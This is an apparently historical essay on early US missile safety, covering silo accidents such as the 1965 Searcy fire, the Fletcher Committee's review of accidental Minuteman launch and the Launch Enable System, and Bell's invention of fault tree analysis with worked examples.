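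According to the handbook, some launches also failed because gyroscopes and electrical plugs were fitted the wrong way round. A gyroscope senses which way a missile is turning. If it is reversed, the guidance system registers a turn to the left as a turn to the right and steers further left, so every correction makes the error worse. Technicians could have caught the mistake by turning the instrument by hand and checking which way the engines swivelled. Designers could have prevented it with mounts and plugs that fit in only one position, which would have been cheap and in line with Wood's 1946 advice to give people fewer chances to make mistakes.

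In the same passage, the handbook attributes other launch failures to crews who skipped steps in their procedures and to managers who went ahead despite signs that they shouldn't, because they were behind schedule. The descriptions are too short to identify particular launches, since so many early ones failed.

### The fire near Searcy, August 1965

The Searcy fire started at Launch Complex 373-4 during Yard Fence, an Air Force programme to strengthen Titan II sites against nuclear attack. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, contractors were welding blast doors, improving the hydraulic system and installing lighting. The missile was still in the silo with its tanks full. Time's *Disasters*, published days after the fire, reported that the site had been out of operation for nearly six weeks and that the warhead was in storage at Little Rock Air Force Base.

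At about 1 p.m. on 9 August, 55 men were working in the nine-level silo. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Accident (1965)*, investigators concluded that a welder on Level 3 accidentally hit a hydraulic line with his welding rod, and that the line burst and its spray caught fire. Heat and smoke filled the shaft and the lights went out.

On Level 2, a group of men rushed for the emergency ladder. Gary Lay, seventeen and on his first day at the site, instead went through the flames and reached the cableway to the control centre. Hubert Saunders, who knew the layout from other launch complexes, got there from Level 1. Lay and Saunders were the only survivors. The fire used up the oxygen in the shaft and 52 men suffocated. Another drowned in hydraulic fluid.

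While Air Force crews recovered the bodies, they faced the risk of a much larger accident. The power failure had stopped the air-conditioning, and the missile's oxidiser boils at about 70 degrees Fahrenheit (21 Celsius). By ten o'clock that night the silo had reached 80 degrees, hot enough to threaten an explosion, but then it began to cool.

The death toll of 53 is well established. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *August 9, 1965* also gives that figure and calls the fire the worst disaster in the history of the American missile programme. A former propellant technician, in *EMAILS FROM PTS/Warhead Tech TROUPS ABOUT FUEL LEAKS*, remembers 54 deaths and a warhead on the missile, but the other accounts contradict him on both points. Early press reports such as NZPA-Reuter's *53 Die In Missile Silo Explosion* described an explosion as well as a fire. The missile itself had not exploded.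 It returned to service and blew up in another silo in 1980.

The investigators attributed the disaster to human error, but they also said that the silo's inadequate ventilation, the lack of an independent power supply for its lift, and the absence of an alternative way out had contributed to the heavy loss of life. The welder's mistake explains how the fire started, but these features and the decision to have so many men in the silo during the welding explain why one burst line killed 53 people.

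Most of the measures that would have helped were ordinary in 1965. The contractors could have drained or shielded the hydraulic lines near the welder, or kept other workers out of the shaft until he had finished. Industrial plants already took such precautions, and the site was out of operation, so a slower schedule would not have taken another missile off alert. A separate power supply for the lift was also affordable. Cutting a second exit into a finished silo would have been expensive and might have weakened it against attack, so designers needed to decide on one before construction.

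The Air Force suspended modification work at its Titan II sites during the investigation, according to an Associated Press report reprinted in US Deadly Events' *1965 — Aug 9, Titan II ICBM silo fire leading to workmen suffocation*. The propellant technician recalls that crews later had to remove the missile before such work began. If he is right, the new rule guarded against a propellant explosion, but it would not have saved the men at Searcy, because the fire that killed them did not involve the missile's propellants.

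The Air Force had a system safety specification for missiles before the fire at Searcy, but according to the Air Force Safety Agency, the 1962 specification covered only the period from initial design to installation and checkout. In June 1966, ten months after the fire, the Air Force extended a later version to modernisation and retrofit, the kind of work under way at Searcy. The agency does not connect the revision with the fire, so the timing may be a coincidence.

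### Was it because there was no pilot to blame?

The Air Force usually blamed aircraft accidents on pilot error, but missiles had no pilots. Leveson writes that investigators traced a large percentage of the early missile losses to deficiencies in design, operations and management. This account implies that blaming a pilot allows an investigation to end early, whereas the missile investigators had to keep looking. A proper test of this idea would compare aircraft and missile investigations from the same years, which Leveson does not do.

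At Vandenberg, nobody could reasonably have blamed the crew for lowering a missile they were not going to fire, so it was hard to avoid asking why the lift could not hold it.

Missiles had no pilots, but they had technicians, crews and managers, and investigators did blame them. Two of the three kinds of deficiency that Leveson lists, operations and management, concern what people did. At Searcy the investigators found a human error but still examined the ventilation, the lift and the exits, so having someone to blame did not stop them from looking at design. Earlier weapons without pilots had not led to a new safety discipline either. Snark, an Air Force cruise missile of the 1950s, fell into the sea off Florida so often that people joked about "Snark-infested waters".

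The Ballistic Missile Division opened its system safety office in July 1960, five months before the Vandenberg accident, and the Air Force issued its first missile safety specification in 1962, before any of the four Atlas F silos exploded. The Atlas F explosions, which a caption in Leveson's article describes as one of the signals that system safety was needed, therefore cannot have started the work, though they may have strengthened the case for it. Lewis and Haug, in *The System Safety Handbook*, claim more cautiously that silo accidents before Minuteman probably supplied at least part of the incentive.

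The cost of correcting every silo and the danger of a nuclear accident probably mattered more than the absence of a pilot, since both would have been reasons to examine the design even if someone had been aboard. But without a pilot, accidents could not be blamed on pilot error, an explanation that many aviation engineers had doubted for years. This may have made it easier for those engineers to get others to listen.

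### The causes side by side

In the table, "known" means engineers of the time already used the measure or had good reason to think of it. "Hindsight" means the case for the measure depends largely on knowing what happened.

| Accident | Task under way | Design fault | Procedural or management fault | Measure that could have prevented it or limited the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-16, October 1960; from under 80 to well over 100 dead | Repairs to a fuelled missile before launch | One device could start an engine on the ground | Repairs with full tanks and people around the missile | Clear the pad (known, cheap); block the upper engine until the stages separate (possible, partly hindsight) |
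| Titan I at Vandenberg, December 1960; no deaths | Lowering a fuelled missile after a rehearsal | Lift balanced only for raising a full load | No trial of lowering with a safe load | List every operation and test with ballast (known, cheap) |
| Four Atlas F silos, 1963–1964; apparently no deaths | Practice in loading propellant | Liquid oxygen in a closed shaft with oil and electrical equipment | Repeated full rehearsals | Ventilation and oxygen detectors (known, affordable); practice with liquid nitrogen (hindsight) |
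| Oxygen fire in the handbook, undated; no deaths mentioned | Operational test | Oxygen could build up in the silo | Managers overruled the safety engineer | A fixed oxygen limit for stopping a test (known, cheap) |
| Falling door in the handbook, undated; five dead | Uncertain, possibly work on the hydraulic system | One failure could drop the door | Possibly draining the hydraulics too early | Mechanical props (known, cheap) |
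| Launch failures in the handbook, undated; no deaths mentioned | Assembly and launch | Parts that fitted the wrong way round | Skipped steps and schedule pressure | Plugs and mounts that fit only one way (known, cheap) |
| Titan II near Searcy, August 1965; 53 dead | Modification of a silo with a fuelled missile inside | Poor ventilation, no independent power for the lift, no alternative exit | Welding near hydraulic lines with 55 men in the shaft | Shield or drain the lines and clear the shaft (known, cheap); a second exit (known, but costly after construction) |

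## Could a Minuteman have been launched by mistake, and what was changed?

None of the silo accidents sent a missile towards a target. In 1960, Pentagon officials began to worry that a Minuteman might be launched by mistake, because its motor was always ready to burn and crews fired it by electrical commands from miles away. In September 1961, a committee under the physicist James Fletcher judged that the first design gave unsatisfactory protection against the accidental launch of one missile and only marginal protection against that of fifty. The committee's three-volume report is in *Fletcher Committee* (1961), a file from the Air Force Ballistic Systems Division, which ran the programme.

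### How a crew would have launched a squadron

A squadron had fifty missiles in unmanned silos and five control centres, each with two officers who looked after ten missiles. Buried cables joined the sites. About a thousand wires ran from each centre, carrying test commands and fault reports as well as launch orders. The committee compared the squadron to one big digital computer.

Only the President could authorise a launch, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. Once his order reached a centre, the two officers there would send a 56-bit launch message through the cables. Equipment at each silo checked the message and passed it to neighbouring sites. A valid message entered at any point would therefore reach the whole squadron, even if an attack had cut many of the cables.

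Each silo's equipment recorded which centre had sent a launch order and ignored further launch orders from that centre. Immediate launch required an order from a second centre. A single surviving centre could launch the squadron alone, but only after a six-hour delay. A crew that thought another crew's order was a mistake could suspend it by sending an inhibit order.

The last check on the launch code was a mechanical decoder wheel in each silo. The wheel moved forward one step for each correct bit of the 18-bit code and sprang back to the start if a bit was wrong. The countdown began if the wheel completed all 18 steps.

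Crews could not select a single missile to launch. They could fire all fifty, either together or one after another over up to half an hour, each at its single preset target. No one could recall a missile after launch. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, contrasts this with bombers. In a crisis, the Air Force could send them towards the Soviet Union and hold them outside Soviet territory until they were ordered to attack or return.

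### Inadvertent and unauthorised launch

An inadvertent launch results from faults, such as a short circuit that imitates a command. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, written in 1963 for a later version of Minuteman, defines it as one in which at least the silo cover has come off and the first stage has ignited. An unauthorised launch is a deliberate launch without the President's order. The committee rated the two dangers separately, and they need different remedies, such as better circuits to prevent stray currents and guards to stop saboteurs.

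A launch could be both deliberate and mistaken if officers misread a message as a genuine order and turned their keys. The designers had provided the inhibit order to stop a launch caused by error, confusion or disloyalty.

### Rubel's objections

John Rubel, a senior official in the Pentagon's directorate of defence research and engineering, sent a memorandum about Minuteman to the Assistant Secretary of the Air Force for research and development on 2 November 1960. Five weeks later it went to General Schriever, attached to a second memorandum headed "Minuteman Operational Characteristics of Concern to DOD" (the Department of Defense). The Air Force Ballistic Systems Division's inventory lists Rubel's memorandum without summarising it, but the Pentagon's later questions suggest what the objections were. The Pentagon asked whether a crew could launch fewer than fifty missiles, switch a missile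 to another target, or interrupt a sequence of launches that had already begun.

These are mostly questions about how to fight a war. But the committee pointed out that the ability to interrupt a launch sequence was a safety requirement, because the first missile or two might have been launched by accident.

The change of government in January 1961 probably helped Rubel. According to *US defense policy, US Air Force doctrine and strategic nuclear weapon systems*, national strategy shifted under President Kennedy from overwhelming nuclear retaliation towards a balance of conventional and nuclear forces. Missiles that crews could fire only fifty at a time suited the older strategy better. Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, wrote to the Secretary of the Air Force in April about Minuteman's "flexibility", and on 14 July about its "flexibility and safety". Twelve days later the Secretary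 of the Air Force gave Fletcher's committee its terms of reference.

The committee had two months to do its work. Its members came from Bell Telephone Laboratories, Harvard, the California Institute of Technology, RAND, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Central Intelligence Agency and elsewhere. One of them, Hendrik Bode of Bell, was a leading theorist of feedback, though the committee did not mention systems theory in its report.

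### What could have gone wrong

An 18-bit code has 262,144 possible values. The engineering subcommittee estimated that a random electrical signal would make the decoder wheel try about ten codes a second, and wrote that such a signal would probably trigger a launch in about fifteen hours. In that time the wheel would make about 540,000 tries, roughly twice the number of possible codes, so its chance of hitting the right one would be nearly nine in ten. The signal would first have to bypass the electronic checks ahead of the wheel, and it would need a large current. The subcommittee did not consider such a current particularly unlikely, given how power supplies can fail.

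As a remedy, the committee wanted the wheel to wait at least a minute after a wrong code, which would raise the average time for the right code to come up by chance from about seven hours to about six months. It also wanted the control centre to monitor the wheel's position at all times, so that a crew would notice if the wheel had started to move.

The inhibit order created another danger. If one centre sent a launch order and another suspended it, the missiles stayed primed, and a single further order from a different centre would launch them. Some crews might not know the squadron was in this state, and somebody had to visit every silo to end it. The committee, which expected officers at such a time to be "quite trigger happy", asked for an automatic reset.

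Maintenance was the weak point for unauthorised launch. One person working in a silo could reach the decoders, learn the launch codes and, with enough time, generate two valid orders and fire the whole squadron. The committee recommended that the codes erase themselves when anyone opened critical equipment, and that two people handle them at every stage from manufacture to maintenance. Intruders could also get into a silo before guards could respond, and the committee had no satisfactory solution to this.

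The subcommittee also worried about tests and exercises, because they involve removing safeguards. It observed that major accidents had happened most often during them. The loss of the Titan I at Vandenberg fitted this pattern, and so did the later Atlas F explosions.

### Why the calculated odds did not reassure

The Division had set extremely small limits on the probability of an accidental launch over ten years. The committee thought probabilities that small had "very little meaning", because the chance that the analysts had overlooked the worst way the system could fail was much higher than the probability they calculated.

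As a hypothetical example, suppose engineers calculate a one-in-ten-billion chance of an accidental launch, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they missed a serious fault, and such a fault would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a launch. The real risk is then about one in a million, ten thousand times the calculated risk. Almost all of it comes from the possible missed fault, so making the known parts more reliable would hardly change it.

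The calculations also assumed that failures were independent. This was doubtful for people, and the committee noted that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts. If each of two officers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of acting wrongly, the chance that both will is one in a million only if neither influences the other and the same strain does not affect both. The committee wanted a wall between the two officers during a launch to prevent coercion.

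The officers were the least predictable part of the system. The committee described their work as a job in which "the well done job is doing nothing". Training could teach them the procedures. According to the University of Arkansas Press' *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016), Minuteman officers have spent two to three months at Vandenberg and another month or two at their bases before going on duty. But in 1961 little was known about how steadily people behave after long periods in a confined space, waiting for an order. The summary volume calls for a study of confinement and of responses to continued false alarms. Repeated false alarms may make people slower to respond, and the second volume mentions guards who had to answer frequent ones from the silos' intrusion detectors.

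None of this gave the committee a better estimate of the risk. It asked for more realistic estimates of failure and for continuing analysis, while accepting that analysts would never find every defect. The subcommittee remarked that the only fully effective test of safety from unwanted launch would be to keep the 600 armed missiles on alert across the northern plains.

### A safety directive written for people

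Department of Defense Directive 5030.15, of 10 June 1960, had already set up procedures for evaluating the safety of nuclear weapons. A Nuclear Weapon System Safety Group had reviewed Minuteman under these procedures and approved it, with reservations about intruders, access to critical parts and the effect of a fire in the silo. The committee agreed that the Air Force had more than met the directive's requirements, but found the directive inadequate for highly automated weapons.

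The committee argued that nuclear safety rules had usually governed people's conduct, such as who may touch a warhead and how many people must be present. In Minuteman, machinery had taken over many of these people's tasks. An officer can rewrite a procedure in days, but changing a circuit takes years, so a review early enough to correct what people do may be far too late to correct equipment. Only one of the studies the directive called for came earlier than the last ninety days before operation. The committee thought that most such studies needed about three years' lead time under concurrency, and that the later ones could at most correct human errors.

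It wanted to keep the directive but add a much more detailed supplement for automated weapons. It also recommended a strong technical staff for the safety group, whose members were probably not qualified to examine electronic faults. The Division had also noticed the gap and had asked the Western Electric Company to study how the system might fail.

### The Launch Enable System

The committee's main proposal was a second, separate control that had to arm a missile before a launch command could work. Its first idea was to put one or more people in a hardened room beside every silo, with a switch that cut power to the igniter and the silo door. An electronic fault elsewhere then could not fire the missile unless somebody had closed the switch.

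The Division objected that manning 600 silos day and night would double the missile's operating cost over five years, and that the people would need as much protection from a nuclear attack as the missile. It also argued that engineers would relax their precautions elsewhere if they could rely on a person at the switch. The committee considered that last point a matter of training, but it accepted a cheaper design by Space Technology Laboratories.

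In this design, each control centre had ten switches, one per missile, in an enclosure locked with a four-letter code. While a switch was at "safe", the centre sent a continuous tone to that silo along the Support Information Network, which was separate from the network for launch commands. At the silo, a motor-driven switch interrupted the circuits for first-stage ignition and for removing the silo cover. When an officer moved the switch in the control centre to "arm", the tone stopped and the motor closed those circuits, but the missile still needed a valid launch command.

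A broken cable would also stop the tone and so arm the missile. Space Technology Laboratories chose this deliberately, because if silence had meant "safe", an enemy could have disabled ten missiles with one explosion that cut the cables from a control centre.

The Air Force had made the opposite choice for its bombers. The Office of the Historian's 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* describes a "Fail Safe" concept in which bombers would take off on alert but turn back unless they received a specific instruction to continue to their targets. A Minuteman, by contrast, would arm itself if it received nothing. A bomber crew could wait for a message in flight and still save the aircraft, but a missile might be destroyed while waiting in its silo.

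The system was less safe because it failed armed, but it still gave some protection. If faults left a missile armed for one hour in a hundred, the system would cut the danger from a stray launch command about a hundredfold, as long as the arming fault and the stray command were unrelated. The protection would be weakest when one event caused both, such as a fire that cut the tone and sent false signals down the launch wires. The centre would normally receive a report that a missile had armed, but the designers acknowledged that a silo whose direct lines had failed would arm without any positive indication at the centre.

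A delay before arming might have reduced the risk. The launch network already made a single centre wait six hours, which gave other crews time to object. But a long delay before arming would have held up retaliation after an attack, and the proposal was for immediate arming.

### Cost, schedule and readiness

The first missile was due to be ready for the Strategic Air Command in July 1962, ten months after the committee reported, and later wings of 150 missiles would follow every three months. A major change could take two years to pass through testing and the change control board. The Division also feared that hurried changes would make the missile less reliable or create new ways for it to launch. The committee thought the Division was right to be wary of "quick and dirty" changes. The Air Force had adopted change control because of earlier failures, but the process now made it harder to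 add a safeguard late.

This influenced which design the committee recommended. A scheme from Boeing and John Bower of RAND would have given commanders more control after an attack, but it barely improved safety and could not be ready before the fifth wing. Space Technology Laboratories thought the main parts of the Launch Enable System could go into the first wing. The subcommittee ranked the Launch Enable System as the cheapest and quickest option, but admitted that it did not understand the cost and schedule estimates well enough to comment on them.

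The enabling switches were a safety device, but they also appealed to the Pentagon because they provided some of the selective launch that McNamara wanted. An officer who armed only three missiles could launch only those three. This worked less well in wartime, because if a control centre were destroyed, its ten missiles would arm and respond to the next launch order.

It also made crews slower, since they had to open the enclosure and set the switches. The delay mattered little unless the United States meant to fire before Soviet missiles landed. The existing rules required a launch within two minutes of the signal. This puzzled the committee at first, because speed increased the danger from an impetuous officer, but it decided that speed could help missiles survive an attack. However, planners at the National Security Council had written in July 1960 that it was essential not to launch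 missiles on a false warning, since nobody could recall them. According to one witness, McNamara told Schriever that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that required 10,000 Minutemen (National Security Archive, 2019).

The policy did not last, and Burr finds that launching under attack became a specific option in the American war plan in 1979. The Launch Enable System could not stop a launch that was properly ordered on false information. In one false alarm, which Burr dates to 1980, somebody had put a military exercise tape into a warning computer. President Carter's national security adviser learned of the error just before he was due to telephone Carter.

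The committee said that the Air Force should adopt any measure that increased safety without making the force less useful. It admitted that nobody had settled how to balance the two when they conflicted. Its engineers added that an "oversafe" system was dangerous too, because a country whose missiles could not fire might invite attack.

### What the Air Force adopted

The programme began to act before the committee had finished. On 14 August 1961 its associate director sent Boeing and other contractors a technical directive on protection against unauthorised launch. By December the Strategic Air Command, which would operate the missile, was writing to Schriever about the impact of the "Fletcher Committee Program Change", and in January 1962 about the effect on its schedule. The titles of these documents suggest that the Air Force had accepted at least part of the recommendations and that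 the Command was worried about delay.

| Recommendation | Evidence of what followed |
|---|---|
| Launch Enable System | Boeing's 1963 plan includes "LES" signals and a safety control switch in the later Minuteman |
| Constant monitoring of the decoder wheel | The Division agreed to provide it in the second wing and then refit the first |
| Codes that erase themselves when someone opens the equipment | Changes were under way by September 1961 |
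| Continuing study of failures | Western Electric was at work, and Bell Telephone Laboratories finished a launch control safety study in September 1962 |
| Two-person handling of codes, a wall between officers, study of false alarms, a fuller directive | Not settled when the committee reported |

Boeing does not spell out "LES" in its diagrams, but the switch and signals closely match the Launch Enable System. The diagrams also suggest that the system still failed armed. They show that failing to detect the LES signal when it is present could contribute to an unwanted launch, which makes sense if the signal kept the missile safe.

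The committee believed the Air Force could have included all its safety features two or three years earlier, when engineers were first inspecting the design. The Strategic Air Command was consulted then, but its concerns differed from those the Defense Department and the President's science advisers would have raised. The committee was judging in hindsight, and some of the flaws may have been hard to see on paper. But its claim is convincing for the Launch Enable System, because the design already included both the support network and a safety switch for maintenance crews. Engineers mainly had to connect the two, which they could have done in 1958 or 1959, before any silo was ready.

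## How did the first fault trees work?

Fletcher's committee had asked for continuing study of how Minuteman might fail. Bell Telephone Laboratories finished one such study for the Air Force on 15 September 1962. Its engineers had to find the parts of the launch control system whose failure would significantly raise the chance of an inadvertent launch. Most of the ways this could happen involved several faults at once. For this study Bell invented the fault tree, a diagram that starts from one unwanted event, called the top event, and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

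Ericson's *Fault Tree Analysis* (2000) credits H. A. Watson of Bell, working with A. Mearns, with devising the method in about 1961. The tutorial *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* names only Watson. According to Ericson, David Haasl of Boeing recognised the method in 1963 as a significant tool for system safety, and Boeing began the first major use of it in 1964, applying it to the entire Minuteman system. Two sections of Bell's study are public because Boeing reprinted them, along with rules of its own, in its 1963 plan for the later Minuteman.

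Bell's engineers worked backwards from the launch, asking first what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those causes. They stopped when they reached a circuit or component whose failure rate they could estimate. This let them ignore the many combinations of failures that had nothing to do with a launch. The main alternative is to take one part at a time and ask what would happen if it failed. That suits single faults, but a system with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 possible pairs of failures and 166 million possible sets of three, most of them harmless.

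### A water heater that bursts

Bell's study introduces the method with a household water heater. A gas flame heats the tank. When the water is hot enough, a temperature sensor signals a controller, which shuts the gas valve. If the flame stays on anyway, the pressure rises until a relief valve opens. The top event is a burst tank, and the tree looks like this:

- F: the tank bursts. This needs both of the following (an AND gate).
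  - A: the relief valve fails to open.
  - The gas keeps burning. This needs at least one of the following (an OR gate).
    - B: the temperature sensor fails to signal the controller.
    - C: the controller fails to signal the gas valve.
    - D: the gas valve fails to close.

An AND gate produces an output only when all its inputs are true, and an OR gate produces one when any input is true. Bell wrote the whole tree as F = A(B + C + D), using the algebra of logic that George Boole published in 1854. Each letter is 1 if the fault it stands for exists and 0 if it does not. A plus sign means "or", and terms written side by side are joined by "and".

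Multiplying out the brackets gives AB + AC + AD, the three pairs of faults that can burst the tank. Engineers now call each pair a minimal cut set, meaning a combination in which every fault is needed to cause the failure. The relief valve appears in all three, so even without any numbers, it is clear that anyone with the money for only one improvement should look at the valve first.

If the probability of each fault is known, the tree also gives the probability of the accident. If each fault has a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing, the chance that the gas keeps burning is about three in a thousand, and the chance of a burst tank is about three in a million. Adding probabilities at an OR gate slightly overstates the answer, because two of the faults may occur together, but the error is small when the faults are rare. *A Fault Tree Manual* (DeLong, 1970) gives an example with two faults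 at 0.01 each, where the sum is 0.02 and the exact answer is 0.0199.

The multiplication at the AND gate requires that the relief valve and the other parts fail independently, though they need not fail at the same moment. The relief valve may have rusted shut years before the sensor fails, and Bell's engineers thought a burst was more likely in that order. Nobody notices if the relief valve fails first, but if the sensor fails while the valve still works, water floods the basement and the owner turns off the heater. The simple tree does not show the order of failures, and analysts later added a "priority AND" gate for faults that matter only in a certain order.

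Bell also left out faults that would help, such as a hot-water tap stuck open, which would relieve the pressure and save the tank. Boeing made this a rule for Minuteman. If a false signal had to pass through other equipment to reach the missile, analysts had to assume that the equipment was working properly, even though a breakdown there might have stopped the signal. The rule made the calculated risk slightly too high, which is safer than making it too low.

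### The same logic in a missile silo

Bell defined an inadvertent launch more broadly than Boeing later did, counting any unwanted ignition of the first stage, including one that blew up the missile under a closed silo cover. The tree had three main branches, which covered the equipment that ran the countdown and fired the igniters, the equipment that received and checked launch commands, and the Launch Enable System. Bell confirms that the Air Force had added this system by then and had designed it so that a failure would leave the missile armed. Any one of many faults could arm a missile, so the system's branch consisted mostly of OR gates.

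A small part of the countdown branch shows how the engineers worked downwards. For a stray signal to reach an igniter, a driver circuit had to fire and the signal needed a path through a switch. The path would exist if the switch contact was in the launch position or if a test component beside it had short-circuited. The driver would fire only if it had power and something triggered it. The trigger could come from a fault in the driver or from the amplifier before it, which could be faulty or responding to a false signal from further back. At each step, the engineers had to decide whether any one of the causes was enough or all of them had to be present together.

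The analysis included some faults that could not contribute directly to a launch. For example, a light in the control centre showed the crew when a missile had armed. If the light failed and the missile then armed by mistake, nobody would know, and it might stay armed for months. Bell therefore drew a separate tree for the equipment that reported faults.

Bell's engineers showed how the algebra worked on a larger tree by using a simplified version of the countdown branch for a missile on normal alert. This tree has fourteen gates and eight basic faults, which they labelled A to H. These letters are unrelated to the water heater example. Some intermediate results feed into several gates, which complicates the algebra because the same basic fault reaches the top by more than one route.

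Two rules of Boolean algebra remove the repetition. The first is that AA = A, because a fault that exists twice over is still just one fault. The second is that A + AB = A, because if A is enough, adding B changes nothing. Bell named the two repeated results Y₁ and Y₂ and worked up from the bottom:

- Y₂ = C + D.
- One gate on the left joins (B + C) and (C + D + E). Multiplied out, this is BC + BD + BE + C + CD + CE, which shrinks to C + B(D + E), since C makes every other term containing C unnecessary.
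- An OR gate adds A, so Y₁ = A + C + B(D + E). This is the whole left branch.
- The middle branch is Y₁F(Y₁ + Y₂) + Y₁G(Y₁ + Y₂), which shrinks to Y₁(F + G).
- The right branch is H(Y₁ + Y₂).
- The AND gate at the top joins all three branches, and the result is H(F + G)[A + C + B(D + E)].

Each basic fault now appears once. The top event requires H, either F or G, and one of three further conditions: A alone, C alone, or B with either D or E. This gives eight minimal combinations of faults. The smallest contain three faults, so no single fault or pair could cause the top event in this simplified tree. H appears in all eight, as the relief valve did in the water heater, but here that was hard to see among the fourteen gates of the original drawing.

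### How long a fault lasts

The relief valve is dangerous because it can stay broken for years without anyone noticing. To allow for this, Boeing gave every fault two numbers. The failure rate, λ, is the number of times the fault occurs per hour. The duration, τ, is the time from when the fault occurs until somebody repairs it or the affected equipment shuts down.

Boeing's analysts assigned each fault a duration based on how it would be detected. If normal maintenance detected and repaired it, they counted it as lasting 48 hours. If only a periodic test could reveal it, they added the time between tests. If no monitoring could reveal it, they counted it as lasting until scheduled maintenance.

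Suppose two faults must exist together to cause trouble. During any short interval, the chance that the first one occurs is λ₁ times the length of the interval. It completes the pair only if the second fault is already present, which means that the second must have occurred within the previous τ₂ hours. The chance of that is about λ₂τ₂. Pairs completed by the first fault therefore occur at a rate of λ₁λ₂τ₂. By the same reasoning, pairs completed by the second occur at a rate of λ₁λ₂τ₁. Adding the two gives Boeing's rule for an AND gate:

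λ = λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂)

At an OR gate, either fault alone produces the output, so the rates add to give λ = λ₁ + λ₂. Boeing also derived the duration of each gate's output, which an analyst needs to calculate the next gate up. For an AND gate, the duration is τ₁τ₂/(τ₁ + τ₂), which is half the duration of either fault when both last equally long. For an OR gate, it is the average of the two durations, weighted by how often each fault occurs.

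These rules are approximations. DeLong says they can be used if the failure rates are small and if the durations are short compared with the system's operating life.

The top of the tree gave a launch rate, λ, for one missile. Boeing multiplied this by 50 to get the rate for a squadron, then used the formula 1 − exp(−50λT) to calculate the probability of at least one launch in T hours. When this probability is small, it is almost equal to 50λT.

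An example with invented numbers shows how much the chance of a launch depends on how long faults last. Suppose that a launch needs two independent faults at once, each with a rate of one in a million per hour (10⁻⁶), and that a squadron of 50 missiles stands on alert for ten years, or 87,600 hours. If each fault lasts 48 hours, the launch rate at the AND gate is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × (48 + 48), or 9.6 × 10⁻¹¹ per missile per hour. Over ten years, the squadron's chance of a launch is about 4.2 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 2,400. If each fault instead lasts a year, at the same fault rates, the chance is about 0.07, or one in 14.

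Bell had worked out formulas for the cases in which one or both faults are never found. The table applies them to the same invented missiles.

| What happens to the two faults | Chance of a launch from the squadron in ten years |
|---|---|
| Each lasts 48 hours | 0.0004 |
| Each lasts a year | 0.07 |
| Crews correct one immediately and never find the other | 0.17 |
| Crews never find either | 0.30 |

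In the third row, perfect monitoring of one device cuts the squadron's risk by less than half. For a single missile with rare faults, it cuts the risk by exactly half. The order of events again explains why so much risk remains. If the monitored device fails first, crews correct the fault and nothing happens. If the other device fails first, its fault goes unnoticed, and the next failure of the monitored device immediately completes the pair.

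Bell's engineers also calculated the effect of periodic checks on one of the two devices. They divided the period into n equal intervals and assumed that crews checked the device at the end of each one. For rare faults, the chance that both devices fail together is then about (1 + 1/n)/2 times what it would be without checks. If n is 1, the only check comes at the end, too late to help, and the factor is 1. A single check halfway through (n = 2) lowers the chance by a quarter. Nine checks before the end (n = 10) lower it by 45 per cent, and no number of checks can lower it by more than half.

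The formula gives the same answer whichever device the crews check, even if one fails far more often than the other. Bell's engineers found this surprising and thought it might matter for maintenance. A crew that could test only one device might as well choose the one that was easier to reach. More importantly, the table suggests that testing both devices helps far more than testing one of them more often.

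### One fault in two places

The calculations so far assume that the faults are independent. This assumption fails when the same fault appears in two branches of a tree. In an invented example, a missile can launch only if its safety switch has armed and its firing circuit is live. The switch arms if there is a fire in the cable duct (A) or a relay sticks (B). The circuit becomes live if there is a fire in the duct (A) and its insulation is weak (C). The tree is (A + B)(AC).

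If A and C both exist, the fire has already armed the switch, so the relay does not matter. By Boolean algebra, (A + B)(AC) = AC. If each fault has a probability of 0.01, the correct probability is 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁴. But an analyst who works up the drawing one gate at a time gets (0.01 + 0.01) × (0.01 × 0.01), or about 2 × 10⁻⁶. That is fifty times too low, because the calculation treats the same fire as two independent events.

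Bell illustrated the problem with AB + B + C, which reduces to B + C. If each fault has a probability of 0.01, the unsimplified sum is 0.0201 instead of 0.02. The error is small because the repeated fault, B, is combined at an OR gate. Boeing proved that shared faults can only make the calculated probability too high at an OR gate, but always make it too low at an AND gate. The dangerous error is therefore at AND gates, where designers put their safeguards.

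The error also grows as a shared fault passes through more gates. Bell's simplified Minuteman tree has eight faults. If each is again given an invented probability of 0.01, the reduced formula, H(F + G)[A + C + B(D + E)], gives about 4 × 10⁻⁶. Working through the original fourteen gates one at a time gives about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is too low by a factor of nearly 200,000. A manager who saw only the second figure would have had no reason to doubt it, since everyone expected the risk to be tiny.

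Simplifying the formula removes the error. When that took too much work, Boeing let the analyst keep one copy of the repeated fault and treat every other copy as certain to happen. The answer is then either right or too high. In the cable-duct example, treating the fire as certain in the first bracket makes that bracket certain and leaves AC.

Boeing also warned against dropping a repeated fault because it seemed unlikely. Suppose the fire has a probability of one in a million, while the relay and the insulation stay at one in a hundred. If the analyst drops the fire from the first bracket because it is so much less likely than the relay fault, the formula becomes BAC instead of AC, and the calculated probability is a hundred times too low.

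This works only if someone notices when two entries in the tree are the same event, because the algebra can cancel a letter only against the same letter. If two companies draw trees for their own equipment and use different names for the same power supply, its failure will appear in the combined tree as two independent faults. Two relays from one badly made batch are different parts and should have different letters, but they may fail for the same reason in the same month. An analyst has to think of the common cause and add it to the tree as a separate fault.

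### What the ground rules left out

Boeing's plan set rules so that different companies would draw their trees in the same way. One rule was that failures occur at random, which in practice meant that every part had a constant failure rate and was as likely to fail in its ninth year as in its first. For electronic parts, analysts were to take a rate for three years and apply it to ten unless they had information to the contrary. Bell's engineers had made a similar assumption and acknowledged that it ignored early failures of badly made parts and wear in old ones. They thought it a good but incomplete description of how devices fail.

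Under another rule, the analysis started from the system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated". Boeing also defined a fault as a malfunction from any cause "excluding human intervention". This exclusion may be Boeing's alone because, according to the plan, its definitions do not necessarily apply to the reprinted Bell material.

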